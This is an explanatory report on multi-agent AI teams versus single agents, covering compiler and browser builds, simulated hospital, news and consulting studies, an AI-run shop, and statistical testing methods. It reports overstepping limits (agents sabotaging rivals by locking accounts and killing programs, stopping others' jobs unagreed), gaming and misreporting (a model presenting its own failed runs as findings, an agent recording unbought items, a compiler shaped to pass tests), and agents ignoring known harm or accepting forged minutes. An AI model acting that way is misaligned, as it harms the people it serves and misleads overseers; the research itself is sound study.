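The test's explanation for that query is unconvincing. The explanation given is that a slowdown of about four times per step, plus some memory delays, compounded over a billion steps. But if every step takes ten times as long, so does the whole query, however many steps there are. The version compiled with GCC finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for a billion steps. It probably took a shortcut that the version compiled with Claude's compiler did not, which would mean that Claude's compiler had introduced a fault that checking the answers could not reveal.

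In the same test, Claude's compiler failed to produce a working Linux kernel. It accepted all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, because the tester seems to have used the compiler's own assembler, which Carlini had called buggy, instead of GCC's. On new installations of two common versions of Linux, the compiler could not build even the "hello world" example from its own instructions, because it did not look in the right place for some standard files.

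Regehr (2026), a specialist in compiler testing, discusses results from two tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs. Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen without reporting an error. Ordinary code should fail less often, but the compiler failed on about 9% of these new programs, compared with 1% of the tests in most established suites.

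Experts who read the code judged it more favorably. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, found it surprisingly well organized. But the compiler accepted many programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that declare the same variable twice, so the fact that it reported no errors on the Linux files is less impressive. It also included code for one common optimization, but that code had no effect on the programs the reviewer tested.

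Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He argues in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices served to pass the tests and would not work well beyond them, which fits the results with random programs. He also believes that Claude, although it had no libraries to use, in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another compiler project, from its training data. The reviewer at Shape of Code searched for some of the code's comments elsewhere and found no matches, but a translation into Rust need not preserve comments.

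### Why the compiler was the easier case

A compiled program either gives the right output or does not, and GCC can supply the right output for almost any new test. The agents therefore used the tests to decide what to do next, divide the work and tell when a task was finished. Lattner similarly writes that AI coding works best where success is clear and measurable.

A browser has some of this help, since detailed standards describe how pages should behave and test suites exist for them. But someone still has to decide whether a misplaced icon matters more than a slow page. Lin's agents gave speed too little attention until he added explicit requirements and time limits. When he told them to implement the standards, they spent time on features that few pages use. Comparing screenshots can show that a page looks wrong, but not which of a thousand files is responsible.

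Even the compiler's tests had gaps. A test that checks whether valid programs run correctly cannot show that the compiler also accepts invalid ones, and a test on one computer may not reveal that a file is missing on another. A team of agents can work through hundreds of tests at once, but adding agents does not fill these gaps.

### What happened to the code afterward

Lin admits that the first version of the browser, which lacked JavaScript, was structured in a way that could not grow into a full browser. In a later run, the agents split the program into many separate parts. This left the code badly broken at first, but Lin reports that it worked again within a few days. He also reports that the system ran several times faster because agents spent less time waiting for code to compile. This is evidence that a team can repair a large program, though it comes only from Cursor. Lin told Willison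 that Cursor never intended the browser for real use.

The compiler also became harder to improve as it grew. Carlini tried hard to remove several of its limitations, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. By April, the project's public page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, said that the compiler used its own assembler and linker by default, could build more than 150 additional projects, and passed all 237 regression tests of the PostgreSQL database. But Claude wrote all of the page except one paragraph, which warns that the documentation may contain false claims and advises people not to use the compiler. The page listed no official release, and every optimization setting still did the same thing.

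### Could one agent have done the same?

Neither demonstration compared the team with a single agent given the same budget, so neither shows how much the team contributed. The closest comparison for the browser came from embedding-shapes, who spent three days directing one coding agent to build another browser. It had 20,000 lines of code, about an eightieth as many as FastRender had by then, and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his blog with one image missing and everything else in the right place.

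This showed that building a browser able to display a simple page did not require thousands of agents. Willison had expected the task to need an elaborate team and millions of lines of code. The comparison was unfair, however, because a skilled programmer guided the agent throughout and the browser was deliberately basic.

Carlini had set the same task for earlier versions of Claude, and the results suggest that the model mattered a great deal. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, while the one from Opus 4.6 compiled several. The team's clearest advantage was probably speed. If all 16 agents worked throughout the two weeks, one agent working at the same pace would have needed 32 weeks to do as much.

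## Agents working together in simulated workplaces and a real shop

Outsiders could test the browser and the compiler by running them, but nobody had given the same job to a single agent. Researchers have compared teams with single agents in simulated workplaces, where they can also measure how agents behave, such as whether they notice harm outside their own assignment.

### A hospital program built by one agent or by nine

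In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

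No program can meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while $1,000 pays for treating only 14 patients, or half of the cases at best. The agents therefore have to choose which goal to prioritize. The safety score, the share of sepsis cases caught, reflects that choice as well as their skill.

In one setup, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. These nine agents ran on the same model and shared a folder, but the coders could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and setup about 30 times.

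A second task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the articles were misinformation, and these attracted the most views, so safety and business goals conflicted again. Here the safety score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each setup scored above the basic team.

| Task and model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
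|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sepsis, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| News, all five models | 12.4 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, had by far the largest gap on the sepsis task, where its best team scored 84.2 points above its basic one. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the basic team caught at most about 16% of the cases. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company that had tested a model on one of these tasks could not have predicted how a team would perform on the other.

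### Diffusion of responsibility

People tend to do less about an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for something similar in the agents' logs. A judge model recorded whether any agent had run the assembled program on real data, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in the basic team than with a single agent, even though any of the team's nine agents could have done them. Some agents that noticed the harm left it to another agent, argued that it needed no fixing or ignored it.

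Testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the sepsis gap. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than basic teams, but only 3.9 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these behaviors. This doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. The judge also had each program's final score before it read the logs, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

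On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Agents in the basic teams noticed harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. A possible explanation for the rest of the news gap comes from an earlier study of the same task by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In that study, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, while teams almost always used the language model alone.

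### Why one safety lead did more than eight reviewers

Quesma had suggested that mandatory review would improve its Terminal-Bench team. Srinivasan and colleagues required review in some of their teams, where separate reviewers checked the work, coders checked one another, or the manager checked everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

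A likely reason is that each reviewer approved one part, and a part can work as specified even when the assembled program sends dying patients home. Reviews can also be shallow. In one run that Shen and colleagues describe, an agent designed a news ranking that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the harmful one without mentioning that the two conflicted.

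A group chat lets a coder report a concern but does not require anyone to run the whole program. It closed most of the sepsis gap with Mythos Preview, less than half with Opus 4.7 and none with Opus 4.6.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with a duty to make the finished program safe and permission to change any file. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap. This contrast is better evidence for diffusion of responsibility than the logs, because the researchers controlled who was responsible.

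The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the job, and every coder received it. It did not lead agents to test the program or notice harm more often, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious within their own part. On the news task, the lead alone gained only 1.5 points, while the lead and document together closed 8.5 points of the 12.4-point gap between the basic team and a single agent. Only the combination worked fairly reliably on both tasks, and the Opus 4.6 news team was still about 8 points behind. The study covers only Claude models, and several of its authors work at Anthropic or were funded by it.

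### Better business plans, worse ethics

A team that misses sepsis cases also saves the hospital money, so its work looks good to anyone who measures only cost. Shen and colleagues showed that consulting work can also do well on one measure and badly on another. They wrote ten requests from imaginary clients, based on cases in which US agencies had penalized companies. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real bank had pursued through discriminatory lending. A judge model graded each proposal separately for business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

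Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored 55 points higher than single agents on business value and 48 points lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 100. Single agents refused more requests, which explains about a fifth of the ethics gap. When people graded 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them, they also rated the single agents' work as more ethical. In some teams, agents that raised ethical concerns got no reply, and the other agents left them off later emails.

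The split depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the business advantage fell to 6 points and the ethics gap to 4.5. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's models, and teams of GPT-5 mini produced worse business plans than a single agent because they often formatted their emails incorrectly. When Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the consulting tasks with newer Claude models, they found some gaps with Opus 4.7 and smaller ones with the rest. An ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised Opus 4.1's proposals above the single agent's level.

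### When each agent serves a different person

All these agents worked for one client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person and have no common task, so they are not a team in the usual sense. They do share something limited:

- Researchers' agents run jobs overnight on a shared token allowance. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the allowance was 100 million.
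- Developers' agents need the same testing machines to get their changes into a release before a deadline.
- Patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine patient to make room.
- Personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one person has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The researchers compared these separate agents with a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests. For the clinic, the table gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the patient they displaced unbooked. For the other two settings, it gives the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible.

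| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token allowance | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honored the particular request about twice as often as the separate assistants. In one pass through 74 of the 77 scenarios, separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another used 3.4 billion tokens, and all the arrangements together used 5.4 billion. The coordinator therefore used at most 2 billion, so a larger budget cannot explain its lead.

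The coordinator's real advantage is that it sees every request, but this does not explain the whole gap either. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's facts arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the patients who missed their deadline. The agents often booked a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. Extra instructions, including a rule to give urgent patients a same-day visit, raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but it apparently did not have those instructions.

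In the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they had only the shared calendar and patient notes, but 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages.

With the token allowance, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results at every group size. In the personal assistant setting, letting only a lead place the order had almost no effect, because the assistant that placed the order had usually been sent the request but often hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked an order until the assistant had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block.

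Identical agents also tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. The different numbers probably helped the agents make different choices.

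A group of agents can also achieve a good overall result while treating some people badly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A Claude model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

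Agents can behave much worse when no compromise is available. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by locking their accounts or running scripts that kept killing their programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the conflicts ended in a truce, while most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or not at all.

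### A shopkeeper gets a manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have run a small shop with real customers and money. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, one agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

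Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the companies switched to Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. They also added two agents. Seymour Cash, the manager, set sales targets and approved financial decisions, and Clothius designed and ordered custom products such as T-shirts.

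The business improved but was still small. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* puts total sales across its seven machines at just over $14,000.

Seymour Cash's record as manager is mixed. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop may not have saved anything, because a refund gives up all of a sale's revenue and a discount only part of it. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message to Claudius, it miscalculated how far the shop was from its quarterly sales target by $63.55. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic tightened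 their instructions.

Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, especially a rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than the manager, partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to sell food and drinks. Some of Clothius's custom products made a decent profit.

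Anthropic does not count the agents' errors, but some of those it describes would have been serious in a larger business. Both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The contract might have been profitable, and a chart of weekly profits would not have shown that it was illegal. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

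### Forged board minutes

Anthropic's employees were friendly customers who had begun to tire of tricking the AI shopkeeper. Late in 2025, the company let journalists try, and The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in its newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists persuaded the first version, which had one agent, to give everything away and to buy a PlayStation 5, and it lost more than $1,000.

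The second version had a newer model and the manager, and for a while it refused such requests. Then a reporter posted forged board minutes that suspended the manager's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told the manager, Seymour Cash, that the minutes looked like fraud, and Seymour Cash demanded confirmation from named members of staff. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the forged minutes, and everything was free again.

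Both agents had recognized the danger, so the manager did not fail for lack of information. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. A second agent that reads the first one's messages and runs on the same model is not an independent check. The newsroom test introduced the manager and a different model at the same time, so it cannot show whether the manager delayed the collapse.

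### Repeatable offices and unpredictable customers

A simulation lets researchers change one thing, such as naming a safety lead, and repeat the job 30 times. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an outsider's attempt to do this in a simulated company with its own service tickets, bills and messages, where a team and a single agent could start from the same situation. The author found it "really hard" to design a good test. A simulation contains only the problems its designers put there. Srinivasan and colleagues made the goals impossible to reconcile, so their results show how teams choose when they have to, but don't measure how often real work forces such a choice.

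Nobody at Anthropic planned the onion contract or the forged minutes, and a simulation might never have included them. But the shop ran only once, and its model, tools, instructions, number of agents and customers all changed during the same months. The sales figures therefore cannot confirm Anthropic's informed judgment that procedures helped more than the manager.

Andon Labs has since moved on to stores and cafés, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Lukas Petersson, the company's chief executive, says in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that he doesn't think humans could do much better at the vending business. But when about 25 journalists at Fortune tried an Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. In September, *A Visit to San Francisco's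 AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a report by the news site SFGATE that the company's San Francisco store had no customers and was losing money fast. Neither account compares the lead agent and its helpers with a single agent running the same store.

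## How to test a team on real work

A study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, comes closer to what a buyer needs than a simulated hospital or a shop in an office, which don't show how a team would handle another company's work. However, the study covered only single models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees, which no model met. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

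Single models can also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. If a team disappoints on a real job, the cause may be the models in it rather than the way they work together. A tester can find out only by giving the same job to a single model.

### What Epoch's scores mean

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how an earlier round in October worked. Each model got 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research, along with its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

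The score is the share of grading criteria that the work met, and 65% is far from good enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Partial credit hides such problems on other tests too. On AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office projects, Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

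The 17-point gap in November is uncertain because it may depend on a few tasks. If that round had about as many tasks as October's, a 60-point difference on each of three tasks would produce nearly the whole gap. The previous versions of the same two models tied at 65% in October.

Still, an index can hide differences that matter to a buyer. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software. The ranking also depends on whose work the test uses. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

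### Sixteen right answers in a row

Epoch gave each model one attempt per task in October, so those scores can't show whether a model would do as well again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 models answered much easier questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each prompt six times, without tools.

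The main measure is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The family's score is the product of the estimated chances for its four prompts. The model attempts each prompt six times, and a single wrong answer in those 24 attempts lowers the score from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at that prompt leave out the wrong one.

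The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on one try (%) | Right 16 times in a row (%) | Expected if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points over one try and by 29.4 points over sixteen tries. The models beat the figures in the last column because their failures cluster on certain prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time.

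A model that failed one prompt in a family of four near-copies was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one prompt. A buyer who tests a system on one invoice therefore learns less than they might expect about how it will handle the next. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a reviewing model from another developer would not reliably have caught the mistake.

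These rates do not apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set, but the researchers did not ask them to answer the same prompt repeatedly.

### Choosing the tasks and the opponent

A company considering a team of AI models can start by testing it on jobs its own staff finished recently. It should draw the jobs at random from its records, leave the vague instructions and disorganized files as they were, and keep the jobs unpublished so that no developer can tune a system on them. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private for a similar reason.

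Easy jobs belong in the test set too. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it keeps the test difficult, but the average score no longer describes all of Epoch's work. A test without easy jobs would also miss any cases where handoffs between models worsen work that one model already does well.

The single-agent baseline should be the team's best member at this kind of work. An index may not identify that model, so the company can run a short trial on jobs kept out of the main test. If it instead picked the highest scorer from the main test, luck would inflate the baseline's score.

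The single model needs the same files and tools as the team, and a harness that suits it. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs each model in the strongest harness available for its family. The reasoning setting also matters, because a team of models on high settings could beat one model on a low setting without any benefit from teamwork. Raising the setting from low to the highest level lifted Sonnet 5.5's score for 16 right answers in a row from 35.3% to 67.6%.

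PACE tracks six resources, and money is the obvious one for most buyers to match, so the single model gets a budget for each job equal to the team's cost.

### Grading without knowing who did the work

People who know the work should grade it without knowing which system produced it. The same person grades both results for a job, in random order, after someone else has removed names and other giveaways. Mixing in some work by employees shows whether people actually meet the standard. It matters whose work the systems are compared with, because two Claude models in Epoch's November study reached a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center but not an employee's.

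For each result, the grader records whether they would accept it unchanged and, if not, how many minutes they need to correct it. Those minutes make it possible to weigh quality against price. Suppose the team's work costs $6 and needs 20 minutes of correction, while the single model's costs $3 and needs 25. If the grader's time costs $60 an hour, the totals are $26 and $28, so the team is slightly cheaper overall despite its higher initial price.

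Human graders' standards drift as they work. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition and discovering, with the help of a script, that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. In a test with hundreds of results, the same grader should regrade a few of them later, and a second expert should grade a sample.

A judge model would be much cheaper, and it works well enough when answers are short. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model graded every answer, and a second model flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. Longer work is harder to check. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a fake 3D rendering by GPT-5.5, which a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. It also cites OpenAI's finding that an automated grader for professional tasks agreed with experts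 about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work, which is a good reason not to use the team's own models as graders.

### Measuring reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs, so the tester runs both systems five times on at least part of the set and calculates the consistency rate. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, which the tester checks using the deliberate disruptions described below.

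A system's failures are predictable if it gives warning of them. The tester can have each system rate its confidence in every result, then see whether the results that graders reject are the ones with low ratings. If they are, an employee can check only the low-rated results and accept the rest. A team that fails slightly more often could then be the better choice if it flags its failures.

To assess safety, meaning how much harm failures do, graders should mark errors that would have lost the company a client or broken a law, because an average score hides them. Even a large test provides little evidence about rare disasters. If none occurs in 625 independent jobs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200 (the usual 95% upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of jobs).

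These calculations are easy to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the consistency formula in their paper after readers found a mistake in an earlier version. A company that keeps its tasks private can still publish the outcome and cost of every run so that others can check the arithmetic.

### Breaking the team on purpose

Meiklejohn notes that the popular benchmarks don't test how a team recovers when an agent fails. A tester can measure this by causing failures. In some jobs, chosen at random, the software can replace a worker's result with an error message, and in others with a plausible result that contains one wrong figure. The agents should easily notice the error message, while the wrong figure tests whether any of them checks what it receives. The tester should record whether the team finished the job, whether it told the customer what was missing, and how much more it spent.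 Quesma's team had an unplanned failure of this kind when its executor refused three security tasks, and it did not recover in any of 15 attempts. The tester should also disrupt the single model's work in a similar way, for example by disabling its search tool.

An incomplete brief is a more ordinary problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work with 50 simulated cases, includes a case in which a homeowner who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve her right to exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax, but it did not warn her that she would lose this right around the end of August 2027 if the sale was delayed. In a team, the orchestrator might pass a worker only the two proposed dates, leaving the worker unable to notice the deadline.

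The company can test for this by removing from the customer's request a fact that its staff originally had to ask about. A good system asks for the fact or states its assumption instead of guessing. Removing a fact only from the orchestrator's brief to a worker would show whether the team can repair a bad handoff.

The third disruption is to replace a model in the pool while leaving the instructions unchanged. In practice, this sometimes happens without the customer requesting it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their prompts in the summer, but it was retired before they ran the final tests, and its requests went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Versions can differ greatly. When scored on getting 16 right answers in a row, Fable 5.1 reached 49.7% and Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%. A better model may still fit a team badly if it writes longer handoffs or refuses different requests.

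These trials need fewer jobs than the main comparison because the effects are likely to be large. If disabling a worker changes the outcome on 30% of jobs and lowers the success rate by 20 points, a trial of 56 jobs has an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### How many tasks the main comparison needs

When both systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one completes and the other fails can separate them. Let q be the share of such tasks and d the true gap in success rates. The number of tasks needed is approximately

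n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the systems are equally good, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap.

Suppose the outcomes differ on 20% of tasks and the team is truly five points better, so it wins on 12.5% of the tasks and loses on 7.5%. With q = 0.20 and d = 0.05, the formula gives about 625 tasks. The team would typically win about 78 of those and lose 47, a gap that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

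On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the same size as DRACO, a team with a five-point advantage would typically win about 13 of the 20 tasks with differing outcomes and lose about 7. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The team would need at least 15 wins to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, which would happen only about one time in five. Those 15 wins would show a lead of at least ten points, twice the team's real advantage.

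Many current benchmarks are about this size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations behind the company's main index, and six of them have 132 tasks or fewer. Benchmarks this small can distinguish models that differ widely in ability, but not a team from a single model that is almost as good.

The next table gives the approximate number of tasks needed for other gaps.

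| Share of tasks with different outcomes | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 75 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 625 | 155 |
| 40% | 3,490 | 1,250 | 310 |

Giving partial credit can reduce the number of tasks needed. For scores on a scale, the formula becomes n ≈ 7.85s²/d², where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two systems' scores on a task. If s is 20 points, 126 tasks are enough to detect a five-point gap. But these scores measure how many criteria a system meets, and Epoch's results show that a system can meet many criteria without producing work that anyone would accept.

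Repeated runs help less. If half the variation in the paired differences comes from chance in individual runs, running both systems five times on each task lowers the number of tasks needed from 625 to about 370 but raises the number of runs to grade from 1,250 to about 3,700.

Grading errors increase the number of tasks a test needs. If graders misjudge 5% of results at random, they create false differences between the systems and shrink a real 5-point difference to 4.5 points. The test then needs about 990 tasks instead of 625, so adding another grader may cost less than running the extra tasks.

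### Is such a test too slow?

The obvious objection is that the models will have changed before anyone finishes the test. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index. At that price, running 625 tasks once with a single model would cost about $16,600. Running them again with a team that costs twice as much, as Quesma's did, would bring the total to about $50,000. The organizers of Schipper's competition allowed 20 to 30 minutes to judge each report. Grading all 1,250 results at that pace would take about 420 to 625 hours. Only about ten weeks passed between the release of Fable 5.1 and O'Shei's article on Fable 5.2.

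Epoch's two rounds also support the objection. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied in October, but their successors were 17 points apart less than a month later. If the tasks were comparable, a buyer relying on the October result would already have been wrong.

But the same two rounds show that a test is quicker to repeat, because the tasks, grading criteria and trained graders can be reused. An earlier post, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking at intervals how well AI does them. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their prompts in July, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out afterward.

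Some kinds of work are also cheap to test. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks and published the results the day after the model's release. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, and a typical run took 5.4 minutes. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded 58 times, but Opus 5 cost $120 in total and typically took 9.7 minutes per run. Twenty-one tasks are too few to show that the models are equally good, but the differences in cost and speed are large enough to be useful.

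A buyer may not need to detect a five-point gap. Suppose a team would have to complete 15 more jobs out of every 100 than a single model to cover its extra cost. If both complete the same number of jobs in a 100-job test, but their outcomes differ on 20 of them, the margin of error is about nine points. A 15-point advantage is outside that margin, so the buyer can reject the team. If the result is closer to the break-even point, the buyer can add more jobs, as long as it decides in advance when to check the results and what would make it stop. Checking after every job and stopping at the first good result would raise the risk of a false positive well above 5%.

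Rerunning the same 100 jobs whenever a provider replaces a model can show whether the team's results have become worse. This check would probably detect a drop of 15 points but could easily miss a drop of five. A team whose models change every month or two may have a small advantage and lose it before anyone can confirm it.
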